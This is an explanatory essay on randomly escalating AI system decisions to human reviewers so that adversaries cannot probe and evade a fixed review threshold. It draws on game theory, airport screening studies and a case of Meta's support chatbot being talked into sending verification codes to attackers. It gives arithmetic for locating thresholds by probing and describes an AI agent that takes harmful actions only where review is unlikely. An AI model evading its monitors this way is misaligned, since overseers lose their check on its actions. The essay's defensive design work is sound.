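# Random escalation to human review when adversaries probe an AI system's threshold

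## When does an AI system hand a case to a person, and why might it do so at random?

Escalation means handing a case to a human reviewer before an automated system acts on it. Banks escalate suspicious card payments, social networks escalate posts that may break their rules, and hospitals escalate scans that are hard for software to read. The AI system handles most cases and a small group of people handles the rest, so the operator needs a rule for sorting them. Most operators set a risk cut-off, send cases above it to a person, and let the system handle the others alone. Random escalation adds chance to that rule, so a case of a given kind goes to a person with a probability the operator chooses.

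Account support illustrates the problem. When Meta (2026) announced the worldwide release of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram, it said the assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings itself. People would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against the disabling of an account. Within weeks, hackers were using the assistant to take over Instagram accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a hacker only had to tell the chatbot to send the verification code to an address the hacker controlled. This worked on any account without two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and Meta notified at least 20,225 people that they had lost control of their accounts. The incident dates from 17 April 2026, and Meta identified the flaw on 31 May, according to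 Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*.

Meta blamed a bug in a separate piece of code, which failed to compare the address in the request with the one on file. That check should run on every request, and random review should not replace it. But many account changes can't be verified so simply. Someone who has lost both a phone and an old mailbox really does need a new address on the account, and a thief will tell the same story. The assistant can weigh the signs Meta mentions, which are a login from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile. Each is harmless alone, though, and the signs don't establish whether a request is genuine. There are also too many requests for people to read them all.

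The risk score is the system's estimate of how likely or how harmful a bad outcome is if the system acts alone. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) uses a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the AI's answer is wrong. Under a fixed threshold, the system escalates every case above a set risk score and none below it. The review rate is the probability that the system escalates a case of a given kind, so a fixed threshold makes every review rate either zero or one.

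Review capacity is the number of cases reviewers can examine in a given period. The detection rate is the probability that a reviewer who sees a harmful case recognises it. This rate will usually be below one, because a reviewer reading the thief's story may have little more evidence than the assistant had.

### With no adversary, a threshold is enough

If nobody reacts to the review rule, the mix of harmful and harmless requests stays the same whatever the operator decides to review. Choosing cases at random then provably gains nothing.

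Sort the cases into groups by risk score. Group *i* holds nᵢ cases, each with expected harm hᵢ if the system acts alone. Reviewers have detection rate d, and the system escalates group *i* at review rate rᵢ. Then

harm avoided = d × (n₁h₁r₁ + n₂h₂r₂ + …)

while the reviews used, n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …, must stay within capacity. The harm avoided is linear in the review rates: each extra review in a group is worth d × hᵢ, and it is worth that much whether the group's rate is now 1% or 90%. So take one review away from a group with expected harm 2 per case and give it to a group with expected harm 10. With a detection rate of 0.8 the swap gains 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4, and the next swap gains the same again. The operator should go on swapping until the more harmful group has a review rate of one or the less harmful group has a rate of zero. Repeat this for every pair of groups and the result is a fixed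 threshold, with capacity spent from the top down.

In one group, the one where review capacity runs out, the system may send only some of the cases to a person. The cases in that group rank equally, so any way of choosing among them works equally well, including flipping a coin or taking them in order of arrival.

If reviewers judge some kinds of case better than others, the ranking should use expected harm times the detection rate for that kind of case, because reviewing a case that nobody can judge is of little use, however high its score. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

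Statisticians have known the core of this result for decades from studying classification with a reject option, where a classifier may decline to answer. Chow's 1970 paper founded the field. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of posing the problem. Chow's version assigns a penalty to each refusal. The second fixes the error the operator will tolerate among the answered cases and maximises the number answered. The third, which is closest to the situation of a review team with limited capacity, fixes the share of cases the classifier must answer and minimises the error among them. The paper proves that one form of rule solves all three. The classifier answers when the expected loss is below a threshold, refuses when it is above, and randomizes only when it falls exactly on the threshold.

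In Chow's version, the random draw between tied cases doesn't change the expected loss. When the operator has fixed the share of cases that go to a person, the draw splits the tied cases to meet that share. If scores vary continuously, exact ties have probability zero, and Franc and colleagues need no draw.

The best policy still involves no randomness when the reviewers are modelled more realistically. Wang and Rachev model them as a queue, in which each escalated case incurs a fee and delays the cases behind it. They prove that the best policy escalates a case when the expected loss from acting alone is at least the fee plus the loss from the added delay. The threshold therefore rises as the backlog grows. It falls when the AI becomes less reliable, provided that the extra risk outweighs the extra crowding. Once the backlog and the state of the AI are known, the score alone determines whether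 a case is escalated.

All of this depends on Wang and Rachev's assumption that the risk scores of arriving cases come from one fixed distribution. They list adversarial activity among the things that can make an AI less reliable, but in their model it comes and goes at random, regardless of the threshold the operator chooses, whereas real adversaries respond to the threshold.

### What changes when someone responds to the rule

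Someone who has learned by trial or rumour roughly where the threshold lies can reword a harmful request until it scores just below. Disguise means changing an input in this way, with some effort, to lower its risk score without changing its purpose. The expected harm in the group below the threshold then rises because the operator does not review that group. In the formula above, the hᵢ are no longer constants but depend on the rᵢ, so the swapping argument fails. Moving a review from a low-score group to a high-score group would still catch more of the harmful requests people sent in the past, but it also changes what they will send in the future.

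Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and several of its terms apply here. A best response is the choice that gives a player the best result, given what the other player does. A mixed strategy is a plan to choose among actions with set probabilities, for example by reviewing a random 20% of some group of cases. Commitment means fixing a policy in advance and keeping to it after the adversary has responded. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a policy first, and the follower observes it and responds.

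Port security has the same structure. *PROTECT*, by An, Shieh and colleagues, describes a program that has scheduled US Coast Guard patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. The boats cannot be everywhere at once, and an attacker can watch them before picking a target, so the program commits to patrol probabilities and draws the actual patrols from them. The paper illustrates the idea with a small table. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

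| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both choose at the same moment, the leader plays *a*, because *a* gives the leader one point more than *b* whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays *c*, the best response to *a*, so the leader gets 3 points.

If the leader commits to *b*, the row that looked worse in both columns, the follower's best response becomes *d*, and the leader gets 4. If the leader instead commits to playing *a* and *b* with equal probability, the follower averages 0.5 from *c* and 1 from *d*. The follower therefore still plays *d*, and the leader averages 4.5.

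The leader can do better than an even mix. The follower prefers *d* as long as the leader plays *a* less than two-thirds of the time, so the leader can play *a* almost that often and average nearly 4.67. The game roughly fits escalation if *a* means letting a case through and *b* means reviewing it. In this table, *b* gives the leader one point less than *a* in either column, so it helps the leader only by changing what the follower does. (A real review does somewhat better, since it also stops the harmful case in front of the reviewer.) The leader therefore wants to play *b* only as often as it takes to keep the follower at *d*. For escalation, the corresponding quantity is the deterrence rate, the lowest review rate at which a harmful attempt is no longer worthwhile for the adversary.

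The extra payoff from mixing depends on the follower knowing the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Suppose the leader tossed the coin first and showed the follower the result. Half the time the follower would see *a* and play *c*, leaving the leader with 3; the other half the follower would see *b* and play *d*, leaving the leader with 4. The average is 3.5, which is worse than committing to *b*. An operator can therefore publish a review rate, but loses the benefit of randomizing if an adversary can tell which requests will go to a person.

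In general, a leader who moves first and commits to the best mixed strategy does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium of the same game played simultaneously. This result is by von Stengel and Zamir, and *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* contains an easy proof. In a correlated equilibrium, a go-between privately advises each player what to do, and neither gains by ignoring the advice. The guarantee assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs, which an operator can only estimate.

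Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show the same effect in a setting closer to risk scores. A decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting people, who may then change how they look to gain acceptance. In the smallest example, half the population is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and an unqualified person can pass for a qualified one at a cost of 0.5. Every fixed rule gets half the cases wrong, because if it accepts people who look qualified, all the unqualified people make themselves look qualified.

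Suppose instead that the decision-maker accepts everyone who looks qualified and also accepts, with probability 0.5, those who do not. Passing for qualified now raises an unqualified person's chance from 0.5 to 1, which only offsets the effort of the disguise, so nobody bothers. The rule is right about all of the qualified half and about half of the rest, for an accuracy of 0.75. It deliberately makes some mistakes to remove the incentive for disguise. Braverman and Garg also note that without manipulation, a randomized classifier has no advantage in accuracy, which agrees with the proof above.

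But once everyone has shown up undisguised, the decision-maker can see who is unqualified and would do better to reject all the unqualified people. If people expect that, they will go back to disguise. Braverman and Garg prove, under mild assumptions about the costs, that whenever a randomized rule beats the best fixed rule, the decision-maker has a reason to abandon the randomized rule after people have responded. The leader in the Coast Guard table has the same incentive, because once the follower has settled on *d*, playing *a* every time would give the leader a payoff of 5.

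If random checks on low-score requests deter abuse, those checks will turn up almost nothing, and sooner or later a manager will suggest spending the reviewers' hours on high-score requests. That would catch more abuse among the requests arriving now, but without the deterrent, more abusive requests would arrive with low scores. Random review is worth having as a deterrent only if the AI system's operator can resist that suggestion, for instance by fixing the review rates in a written policy that the review team cannot change from one week to the next.

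### Users and the AI model as adversaries

The operator is the leader. Two different parties can be the follower, and they call for somewhat different thinking.

Users are the familiar adversaries, as at Instagram. There are many of them, they can try repeatedly, and they can share a trick that works. A user who is caught may lose an account or some time, or face a criminal charge, but catching one user doesn't stop the others.

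The other possible adversary is the AI model that does the work. An agent that handles account changes might take harmful actions because its training went wrong or because someone planted instructions in a message it processed. If it can predict which actions a person is likely to review, it might take harmful ones only in cases that will probably escape review. The risk score then has to come from something other than the agent, such as a second model that monitors its proposed actions, because an agent that scored its own work could control which of its actions were reviewed.

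Being caught also has different consequences for a model. The operator can retrain or withdraw it, and because every copy shares the same flaws, one discovery can be enough to act on all of them. The risk of being caught deters the model only if its behaviour responds to that risk, which can't be determined from a payoff table. A review that detects a harmful action still blocks it, whether or not it deters the next one.

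### An example in numbers

A hypothetical account-support agent receives 10,000 requests a day. A monitor gives each request a risk score and places it in a low, middle or high band. Reviewers can examine 600 requests a day, or 6%, and they recognise 80% of the harmful requests they see.

An adversary can aim a harmful request at any of the three bands. An undisguised request scores high. Disguising it lowers the score but also makes it less useful to the adversary. For example, a thief gains much more from replacing an account's email address and password together than from a question that coaxes out part of a phone number.

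| Band | Requests a day | Worth to the adversary of getting a harmful request through |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 800 | 1 |
| High | 200 | 4 |

The adversary gains nothing from a caught request and loses 4 units, whichever band the request falls in. If a reviewer sees a harmful request but fails to recognise it, the request goes through and the adversary gets the same full payoff as if no one had reviewed it. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratios between the payoffs matter.

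## How do people find out which cases escape review?

Under a fixed threshold, the operator of this account-support agent would use the 600 daily reviews on all 200 high-band requests and the riskier 400 middle-band requests. The other 400 middle-band requests would go through unreviewed. A thief who knew the threshold could keep each request just below it and gain 1 unit every time without being reviewed.

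The operator doesn't publish the threshold for review, so an adversary has to find it by probing, which means sending trial inputs to learn which ones escape review. How much this secrecy protects the operator depends on how many trials the adversary needs and what they can do with what they learn.

### Seven trials or 246

Suppose risk scores run from 0 to 1, and an adversary can prepare harmless requests with roughly any score and tell afterwards whether a person reviewed each one. The adversary first sends a request that scores 0.5. If a person reviews it, the threshold is below 0.5, and otherwise it is above. Each later request scores at the midpoint of the remaining range and so halves it, leaving a range of width 1/2ᵏ after k requests. Seven requests narrow the range to 1/128, or about 0.008, and ten narrow it to less than 0.001.

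Real probing is messier because adversaries rarely see the score and can't set it at will. But someone who needed ten times as many trials would still send only 70 requests, which are easy to miss among 10,000 a day.

Now suppose the system escalates each case in some group with probability 20%. A single trial reveals very little, since a request that nobody reviewed may simply have been lucky. Even seven in a row will escape review 21% of the time. The adversary has to count, and the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of trials:

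trials = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

To estimate a review rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, an adversary needs about 246 trials, and reviewers will see about 49 of them. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 6,150 trials, of which about 1,230 reach a reviewer. Telling a low rate from zero also takes many trials. An adversary who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% needs 59 trials without a single review.

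The bigger difference is that an adversary who knows the threshold can send the next harmful request just below it, where nobody will read it, while one who knows the escalation rate can't be sure of avoiding review. After 246 trials, the next harmful request still has a 20% chance of reaching a reviewer and, if reviewers catch 80% of the harmful requests they read, a 16% chance of being caught, as it did before the first trial. The trials only help the adversary decide whether to take that risk.

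This holds only where the review rate is above zero. If a random policy never selects some group of cases for review, that group is as safe for the adversary as cases below a fixed threshold.

### The carnival booth

Airport screening has faced the same problem. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that choosing passengers for extra searches by a risk profile could make flying less safe than choosing them at random. They were criticizing the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration had introduced in 1999. CAPS compared data about each passenger with a secret profile to compute a threat index. It flagged the passengers with the highest 3% to 8% of scores on each flight, along with a small number chosen at random. Flagged passengers might face questions, a bag search or a body search, while everyone else went through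 the ordinary checkpoint.

The government kept the profile secret, but passengers would almost certainly notice being searched. On trip after trip, security staff unpacked and repacked all the carry-on bags of Charles Simonyi, Microsoft's chief architect, until he realised that they were doing it only to him.

A terrorist group can find out which of its members an airport screening system flags without learning what is in the profile. It sends a member on an ordinary flight with no weapon and no plan, and he notes whether the system picks him out. If it does, the group sends someone else. Once a member has flown several times without being flagged, the group gives him the real mission. Chakrabarti and Strauss compare the checkpoint to a fairground stall where anyone can step up and see if they are a winner.

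Their comparison holds the number of searches fixed. An airport that can search 8% of passengers thoroughly may choose all 8% at random, or it may choose 6% by profile and 2% at random. If all the searches are random, every attacker faces an 8% chance of a thorough search, however much the group has practised. If the airport also uses a profile, a member whom the profile doesn't flag faces only a 2% chance.

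To turn this into arrests, Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a thorough search catches 75% of armed attackers and ordinary screening catches 25%. They describe both figures as arbitrary. Write C for the chance that the profile flags the attacker. Then

random selection: 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%

profile plus random: 0.75 × (0.02 + C) + 0.25 × (0.98 − C) = 26% + 0.5C

The profile does better whenever C is above 6%. For an attacker with an endless record of clean flights, C falls to zero and the chance of arrest is 26%, three points worse than under random selection. (Their text says four points, but their own figures give three.)

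Three points isn't much. By the formula, if attackers never probed and the profile flagged half of them, the airport would arrest 51% with the profile and 29% with random selection. So the case against profiling depends almost entirely on attackers probing. Chakrabarti and Strauss think they do, citing *Newsweek* reports that Mohammed Atta and the other September 11 hijackers had boarded the same flights in the weeks before the attack to make sure that they raised no suspicion.

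CAPS ranked passengers against the others on the same plane, so a group member could escape the flag once simply because the other passengers had higher scores. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore simulated how many clean flights a group should require before using a member in an attack. The real scores were confidential, so they drew scores from bell curves with a standard deviation of 20. The profiles ranged from moderately good (an average of 50 for terrorists and 30 for everyone else) to very good (70 and 20). Each test flight carried 75 other passengers, and they ran 7,000 attacks for every combination of profile and number of test flights. When the group required four clean flights, CAPS caught fewer attackers than random selection did. When it required six, the threat index no longer helped at all. The quality of the profile made little difference to these results.

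That last result occurs because the simulated group never runs out of recruits. With these settings, the cut-off for the top 6% of ordinary passengers is a score of about 61 under the weaker profile and about 51 under the stronger one. Roughly 70% of the terrorists score below the cut-off under the weaker profile, compared with roughly 17% under the stronger one. The group therefore has to try more people when the profile is better, but it always finds someone the profile misses.

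The argument also depends on the group having varied members, money and patience, and on test flights being safe. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that the authorities will not arrest a passenger who carries nothing illegal, whatever the passenger's threat index. Each test flight requires buying a ticket and spending a day. On an online service, where a trial may take a few seconds and a new account may be free, these conditions are easier to meet than at an airport.

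### When probing discourages

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that an attacker who learns through probing that the system has flagged him may call off an attack that would have had some chance of working.

Martonosi and Barnett give an example with a lone attacker. Ordinary screening would stop him 20% of the time and thorough screening 85%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him, and for simplicity there are no random searches. He will go ahead only if he has at least a 25% chance of success, a minimum they call his deterrence threshold.

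If he doesn't probe, his chance of success is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 41%. That is above his minimum, so he attacks.

If he takes a test flight first, there is a 60% chance that the system flags him. He then gives up, because he knows an attack would have only a 15% chance of success. There is a 40% chance that the system doesn't flag him, in which case he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Overall, he succeeds 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% of the time. This is nine points lower than without the test flight, because he no longer attempts the attacks that would have succeeded despite a flag (0.60 × 0.15 = 9%).

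The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is sensitive to the attacker's minimum. The table varies only that number and assumes that the test flight costs him nothing.

| Lowest chance of success he will accept | Attacks that succeed without a test flight | Attacks that succeed with one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| 15% to 41% | 41% | 32% |
| 41% to 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

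Probing helps the airport in the second row but hurts it in the third. In the third row, an attacker who couldn't probe would stay at home because a 41% chance is too low for him, but a free test flight lets him find out whether he is one of the lucky 40%. Martonosi's 2005 thesis, *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, develops the model further and avoids this case by having attackers give up before they probe if their overall chance is below the minimum. But the thesis also treats test flights as nearly free, which gives an attacker little reason to give up before taking one.

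Group size matters just as much, but its effect depends on whether the members' scores are independent. Martonosi works out both extremes. With no random searches and independent scores, a group of n people finds an unflagged member with probability 1 − Cⁿ. If the system detects every tie between members, so that it flags all of them or none, the probability stays at 1 − C for a group of any size. In the example, having two independent members raises the overall chance of success from 32% to 51%, and having five raises it to 74%. Both are well above the 41% chance without probing. With fully linked scores, the chance stays at 32% regardless of group size.

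Chakrabarti and Strauss assume independence and an unlimited supply of members. Martonosi and Barnett object that this means assuming the intelligence services can't connect dangerous people to one another. That's a fair objection for a terrorist cell. For an online service, whether it applies depends on how well the operator can tell that twenty new accounts belong to one person.

The fourth assumption is that the thorough search stops most attackers. Being flagged during a probe deters an attacker only if it lowers his chance of success below the minimum he will accept. If thorough screening stopped 50% of attackers in the example instead of 85%, a flagged man would still have a 50% chance of success, well above his minimum of 25%, and he would attack anyway. Martonosi and Barnett point out that several of the September 11 hijackers received extra scrutiny and were still able to board.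 For an AI system, the equivalent quantity is the rate at which reviewers recognise harmful requests. If that rate is low, an adversary who learns that a person will read the request has little reason to give up.

Martonosi and Barnett also guess at realistic values, calling their guesses "mildly educated" at best. They assume that ordinary screening stops 20% of attackers, thorough screening stops 50%, the profile flags half of attackers, and the minimum chance of success an attacker will accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 25% to 75%. From these they calculate that 52% of planned attacks succeed. Adding a free test flight to the same calculation raises this to 52.5% for a lone attacker and about 66% for a pair with independent scores. On these guesses, discouragement roughly cancels the average advantage of probing for a lone attacker but falls well short of cancelling it for a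 pair.

An operator of an AI system should probably expect conditions closer to those Chakrabarti and Strauss describe, because trials take little money or effort, accounts are plentiful, and someone who finds a gap can tell others. The discouraging effect is real, but it depends on good reviewers and on linking accounts, so an operator shouldn't count on it without evidence of both.

The two papers are closer on the screening that everyone goes through. Chakrabarti and Strauss recommend improving it, and calculate that if it caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, arrests under random selection would rise from 29% to 42.8%. Martonosi and Barnett's model also favors improving it, though they decline to recommend a policy without knowing the key values. With few random searches, making ordinary screening one percentage point more effective stops nearly one more attacker in every hundred, provided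 that thorough searches improve by as much. Under their guessed values, making the profile one point more accurate stops only about a third as many. In account support, the ordinary screening is the automatic check on every request, such as the comparison of email addresses that was missing at Meta. If that check has no exceptions, there are no cases that skip it for attackers to find.

### Profiles that survive probing

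An operator may still benefit from using a risk score. Chakrabarti and Strauss compare random selection with only one split, 6% by profile and 2% at random, and don't look for the best one. *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security in the Presence of Strategic Attackers* models an airport that can adjust its screening to account for attackers gaming the profile. With the best settings, profiling does at least as well as no profiling on total cost, the share of attackers detected and the number of innocent passengers inspected. The benefit grows as the profile becomes harder to game. However, the alternative to profiling in that model is to send everyone through the same scanner and inspect those who set it off, so the result doesn't show whether profiling works better than random selection.

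Trusted-traveller programs raise the same worry, since a terrorist might join one to get lighter screening. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) concludes that such a program can improve overall security even if some attackers join, but only if many people join and the airport uses the time it saves to screen non-members better. The US Transportation Security Administration keeps random and unpredictable measures throughout the airport and guarantees no member of its own program, PreCheck, the faster lane. Even a member who has had light screening on ten trips in a row can't be sure of it on the next.

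### Is secrecy enough?

An operator can hide both the rule that selects cases and which cases have been selected. CAPS hid the rule but revealed the selections. Chakrabarti and Strauss recommend hiding the selections too, for instance by sending flagged passengers' checked bags through a slower, more detailed scanner that the passengers never see. In the journal version, they add that this should be easier on the internet, where administrators control almost everything a user can observe.

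Escalation is hard to hide because a human reviewer takes minutes or hours where the system takes seconds, and may have to ask the user a question. The operator could delay every answer for as long as a review takes, but then honest users would lose most of the benefit of automation. An AI agent can also notice when its proposed action has to wait for approval.

What reviewers can catch is easier to keep secret than which cases they review. Chakrabarti and Strauss observe that it is difficult to test a bag search without putting a real explosive in the bag, and anyone caught doing so goes to jail. Testing who gets searched only requires carrying a harmless bag. So adversaries will usually know more about which cases go to a person than about which cases that person would recognise as harmful.

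Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested how long a secret rule lasts when people share what they see. Their classifiers are decision trees, which sort cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions. One policy uses a single fixed tree and conceals which one. The other uses two trees and picks one at random for each decision. The paper also proves under what conditions such a mixture beats the best single tree. The people being classified can, with some effort, alter their data to win acceptance. Geary and Gouk measured the share of correct decisions after these changes, weighting both classes equally.

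The experiment used three datasets, on credit card fraud, credit scoring and house prices. In each, the people knew that the operator was using a tree or pair of trees from a list of six, and in one version of the test the operator narrowed the list to two. They took turns adjusting their data based on what the group believed so far and reporting the decision they received. The experimenters made 5% of the reports false. After each report, the group updated its beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Each run lasted up to 2,000 reports, and Geary and Gouk averaged the results over 20 runs.

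With few reports, the concealed single tree did as well as the two-tree mixture or better on the fraud data, and its early lead was much larger on the other two datasets. On the fraud data, that lead had disappeared within 100 pooled reports. By then the single tree was no more accurate than if the operator had published it, and it was less accurate than a fully published mixture. The mixture also lost any benefit it had gained from concealment, but more reports couldn't push its accuracy below what it would have been with both trees public, because the group could learn which two trees were in use but not which one would decide the next case.

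On the credit-scoring and housing data, the group never became certain which tree it faced. On the housing data, when the operator had not narrowed the list, the highest probability the group gave any one tree levelled off at about 30%. The single tree's accuracy still fell to the published level. The trees the group couldn't tell apart were apparently so similar that it didn't need to know which one it faced.

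In a further test, Geary and Gouk used more cautious people, who altered their data only if this would satisfy every tree they still thought possible. On two of the datasets, these people learned nothing by watching, because their data never reached a point where those trees gave different results. When each person was also made to probe deliberately with a probability of 5%, the concealed single trees fell to their published level on all three datasets, while the mixtures kept their advantage.

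The figure of 100 reports won't carry over to other systems, because a real adversary doesn't start with six candidates, one of which is certain to be right, and may not get honest reports from everyone else who has tried. Geary and Gouk also ran these tests at the disguise cost where the mixture had its largest lead over the best single tree: 0.13 on the fraud data, 0.08 on credit scoring and 0.15 on housing. When the disguise cost is very low or very high, the two policies perform about equally. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on these choices. Each pooled report makes a fixed rule less secret, but nobody can report the draw for the next case because it hasn't happened yet.

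Geary and Gouk never changed their trees during a run, but a real operator could move a threshold before adversaries had pooled enough trials to find it. Seven trials may be enough, so the operator would have to move it often. If the operator moved it at random between requests, a given score would sometimes fall above the threshold and sometimes below, which would in effect set a review rate for that score.

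## How likely must a review be before abuse stops paying?

An adversary who has estimated the review rate still has to decide whether a harmful request is worth the risk. Let g be the adversary's gain if the request goes through, L the loss if a reviewer catches it, d the detection rate and p the review rate. The chance of being caught is pd, so on average an attempt is worth

g × (1 − pd) − L × pd

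to the adversary. This falls steadily as the review rate rises, and it reaches zero at the deterrence rate:

p = g / (d × (g + L))

At any higher rate, an adversary who cares only about the average result does better to send nothing.

In the account-support example, L is 4 and d is 0.8, so the deterrence rate is 0.1 / (0.8 × 4.1), or about 3%, in the low band; 1 / (0.8 × 5), or 25%, in the middle band; and 4 / (0.8 × 8), or 62.5%, in the high band. A low-band request is worth so little to a thief that reviewing one in 33 is enough to deter abuse. The operator needs enough review capacity to cover all three bands at once.

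The formula assumes that an adversary who gives up gets nothing. That is true of a thief trying to get into someone else's account, but many people who bend the rules could get what they want honestly, and a lower rate will deter them. A customer who exaggerates an emergency to get quicker service, for example, can usually just wait. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, give the example of a loan applicant who falls just short of the lender's cut-off. The loan is worth 1 to the applicant, and being caught in a lie costs 1. The applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2. By their formula, the applicant will lie if the lender detects less than 20% of false reports and earn the credential if it detects more. Without the credential, the lender would have to detect 40% of false reports to deter the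 applicant from lying.

### When being caught costs little

The deterrence rate depends heavily on L. This table keeps the middle band's gain of 1 and the detection rate of 80%.

| Loss when caught | Deterrence rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0 | 125%, which is impossible |

When L is zero, the formula reduces to 1/d. An adversary with nothing to lose will keep trying as long as there is any chance of success, so the attempts would stop only if reviewers checked every request and never missed abuse. If reviewers sometimes miss abuse, even checking every request deters the adversary only if L is at least g × (1 − d)/d. That is a quarter of the gain when reviewers catch 80% of the abuse they see, and the whole gain when they catch half.

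Many online services are close to the bottom of the table. If an adversary who is caught loses only an account that took two minutes to open, L is two minutes of the adversary's time. Reviews still block the harmful requests they catch, but they don't deter anyone. The operator can try to raise L, for example by allowing risky changes only from accounts with a long history, which an adversary can't replace quickly.

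Poor reviewing has a similar effect. If the detection rate in the example were 40% instead of 80%, all three deterrence rates would double, to about 6%, 50% and 125%. No amount of reviewing would then deter harmful requests in the high band.

### The inspection game

So far p has been a fixed number set by the operator. But reviews cost money, and an operator who finds them unproductive may cut them. In inspection games, the inspector is also a player, with its own costs and choices.

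Game theorists began to study inspection games in the 1960s for arms control. In the game that Melvin Dresher described in 1962, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover, and the other side, which can count the visits, chooses when to break the treaty. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), Michael Maschler let the inspector announce a strategy in advance in his 1966 version, and he let both sides lose when the inspector catches a violation, since for the inspector it means that the treaty has failed. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a chapter published in the *Handbook of Game Theory* in 2002, surveys the field that grew out of this work. Later applications include tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

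The simplest version has one inspector, one adversary and one occasion. Suppose the operator loses 1 unit when it reviews a request and 50 when a harmful request goes through. The adversary's payoffs are those of the middle band. Each cell of the table lists the operator's payoff first.

| | Adversary sends a harmful request | Adversary does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator reviews** | −11, −3 | −1, 0 |
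| **Operator does not review** | −50, 1 | 0, 0 |

The top left cell allows for reviewers' mistakes. The operator pays 1 for the review and has a 20% chance of suffering the harm of 50 anyway, which makes 11. The adversary has a 20% chance of gaining 1 and an 80% chance of losing 4, for an average of −3. (Many versions assume that inspections always succeed, but *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also has a parameter for how efficient they are.)

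No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the operator always reviews, the adversary sends nothing harmful. Reviewing is then wasted effort, so the operator stops, the adversary starts again, and reviewing becomes worthwhile again. In the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both players randomize.

To find it, take the operator first. A review costs 1 and, if the request is harmful, saves 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average. It pays for itself only if more than one request in 40 is harmful. If the share is higher, the operator wants to review everything, and if it is lower, nothing. The operator is willing to mix only when exactly 2.5% of requests are harmful. The adversary, in turn, is willing to mix only at the deterrence rate, 25%. So in equilibrium

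share of requests that are harmful = cost of a review / (d × harm) = 1 / (0.8 × 50) = 2.5%

review rate = g / (d × (g + L)) = 25%

In a band of 800 requests a day, that means about 200 reviews and 20 harmful requests. The operator loses 1.25 units per request on average, whether or not it reviews the request.

### Why a heavier penalty may change nothing

The share of harmful requests depends on the cost of a review, the harm and the detection rate, but not on the adversary's gain or loss. If the operator uses a heavier penalty to raise the adversary's loss from 4 to 9, the equilibrium review rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, but the share of harmful requests stays at 2.5%.

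Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew this conclusion for criminals and the police. He argued that a government can reduce crime only by changing what the police stand to gain or lose. In the example, halving the cost of a review would halve the share of harmful requests to 1.25%. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, meaning that each side's incentives change only what the other side does.

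People find this surprising because they think of the risk of being caught as fixed, like the risk of rain. Someone who faces a fixed 25% chance of review will stop when the loss rises from 4 to 9. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as a force of nature. In practice, a higher penalty might reduce abuse at first. After reviewers had found almost nothing for weeks, the operator might move half of them to other work, and abuse would gradually return.

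The same thing can happen between two AI models. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which one model answers questions and a second decides whether to audit each answer. Both are trained with rewards. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty for the first model reduces auditing and leaves the share of bad answers unchanged. That share depends on the auditor's reward for a catch, the cost of an audit and the penalty for auditing a good answer. But models that learn gradually won't generally settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards throughout training.

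Critics of the paradox have mostly attacked its assumptions. In the exchange published as *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objected that the police and the public meet repeatedly, whereas the model has them meet once. Repetition could matter a good deal, because an inspector who expects to face the same adversaries tomorrow has a reason to keep inspecting today. Tsebelis defended the result, and *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reports it both in a model where each side is unsure about the other and in one where both have more than two options.

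Another objection is that the violator's penalty may also affect the inspector's payoff. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the paradox misleading for tax evasion for this reason, since a fine is also income for the state. If a heavier penalty makes a catch more valuable to the inspector, the share of violations should fall, and the formula above shows by how much. Suppose a permanent ban prevents another 50 units of later harm from the same account. Catching a harmful request is then worth 100 to the operator instead of 50, and the equilibrium share of harmful requests drops to 1.25%. This objection seems to fit AI services well, because nearly all the penalties they use (suspending accounts, withdrawing access, retraining a model) also prevent later harm.

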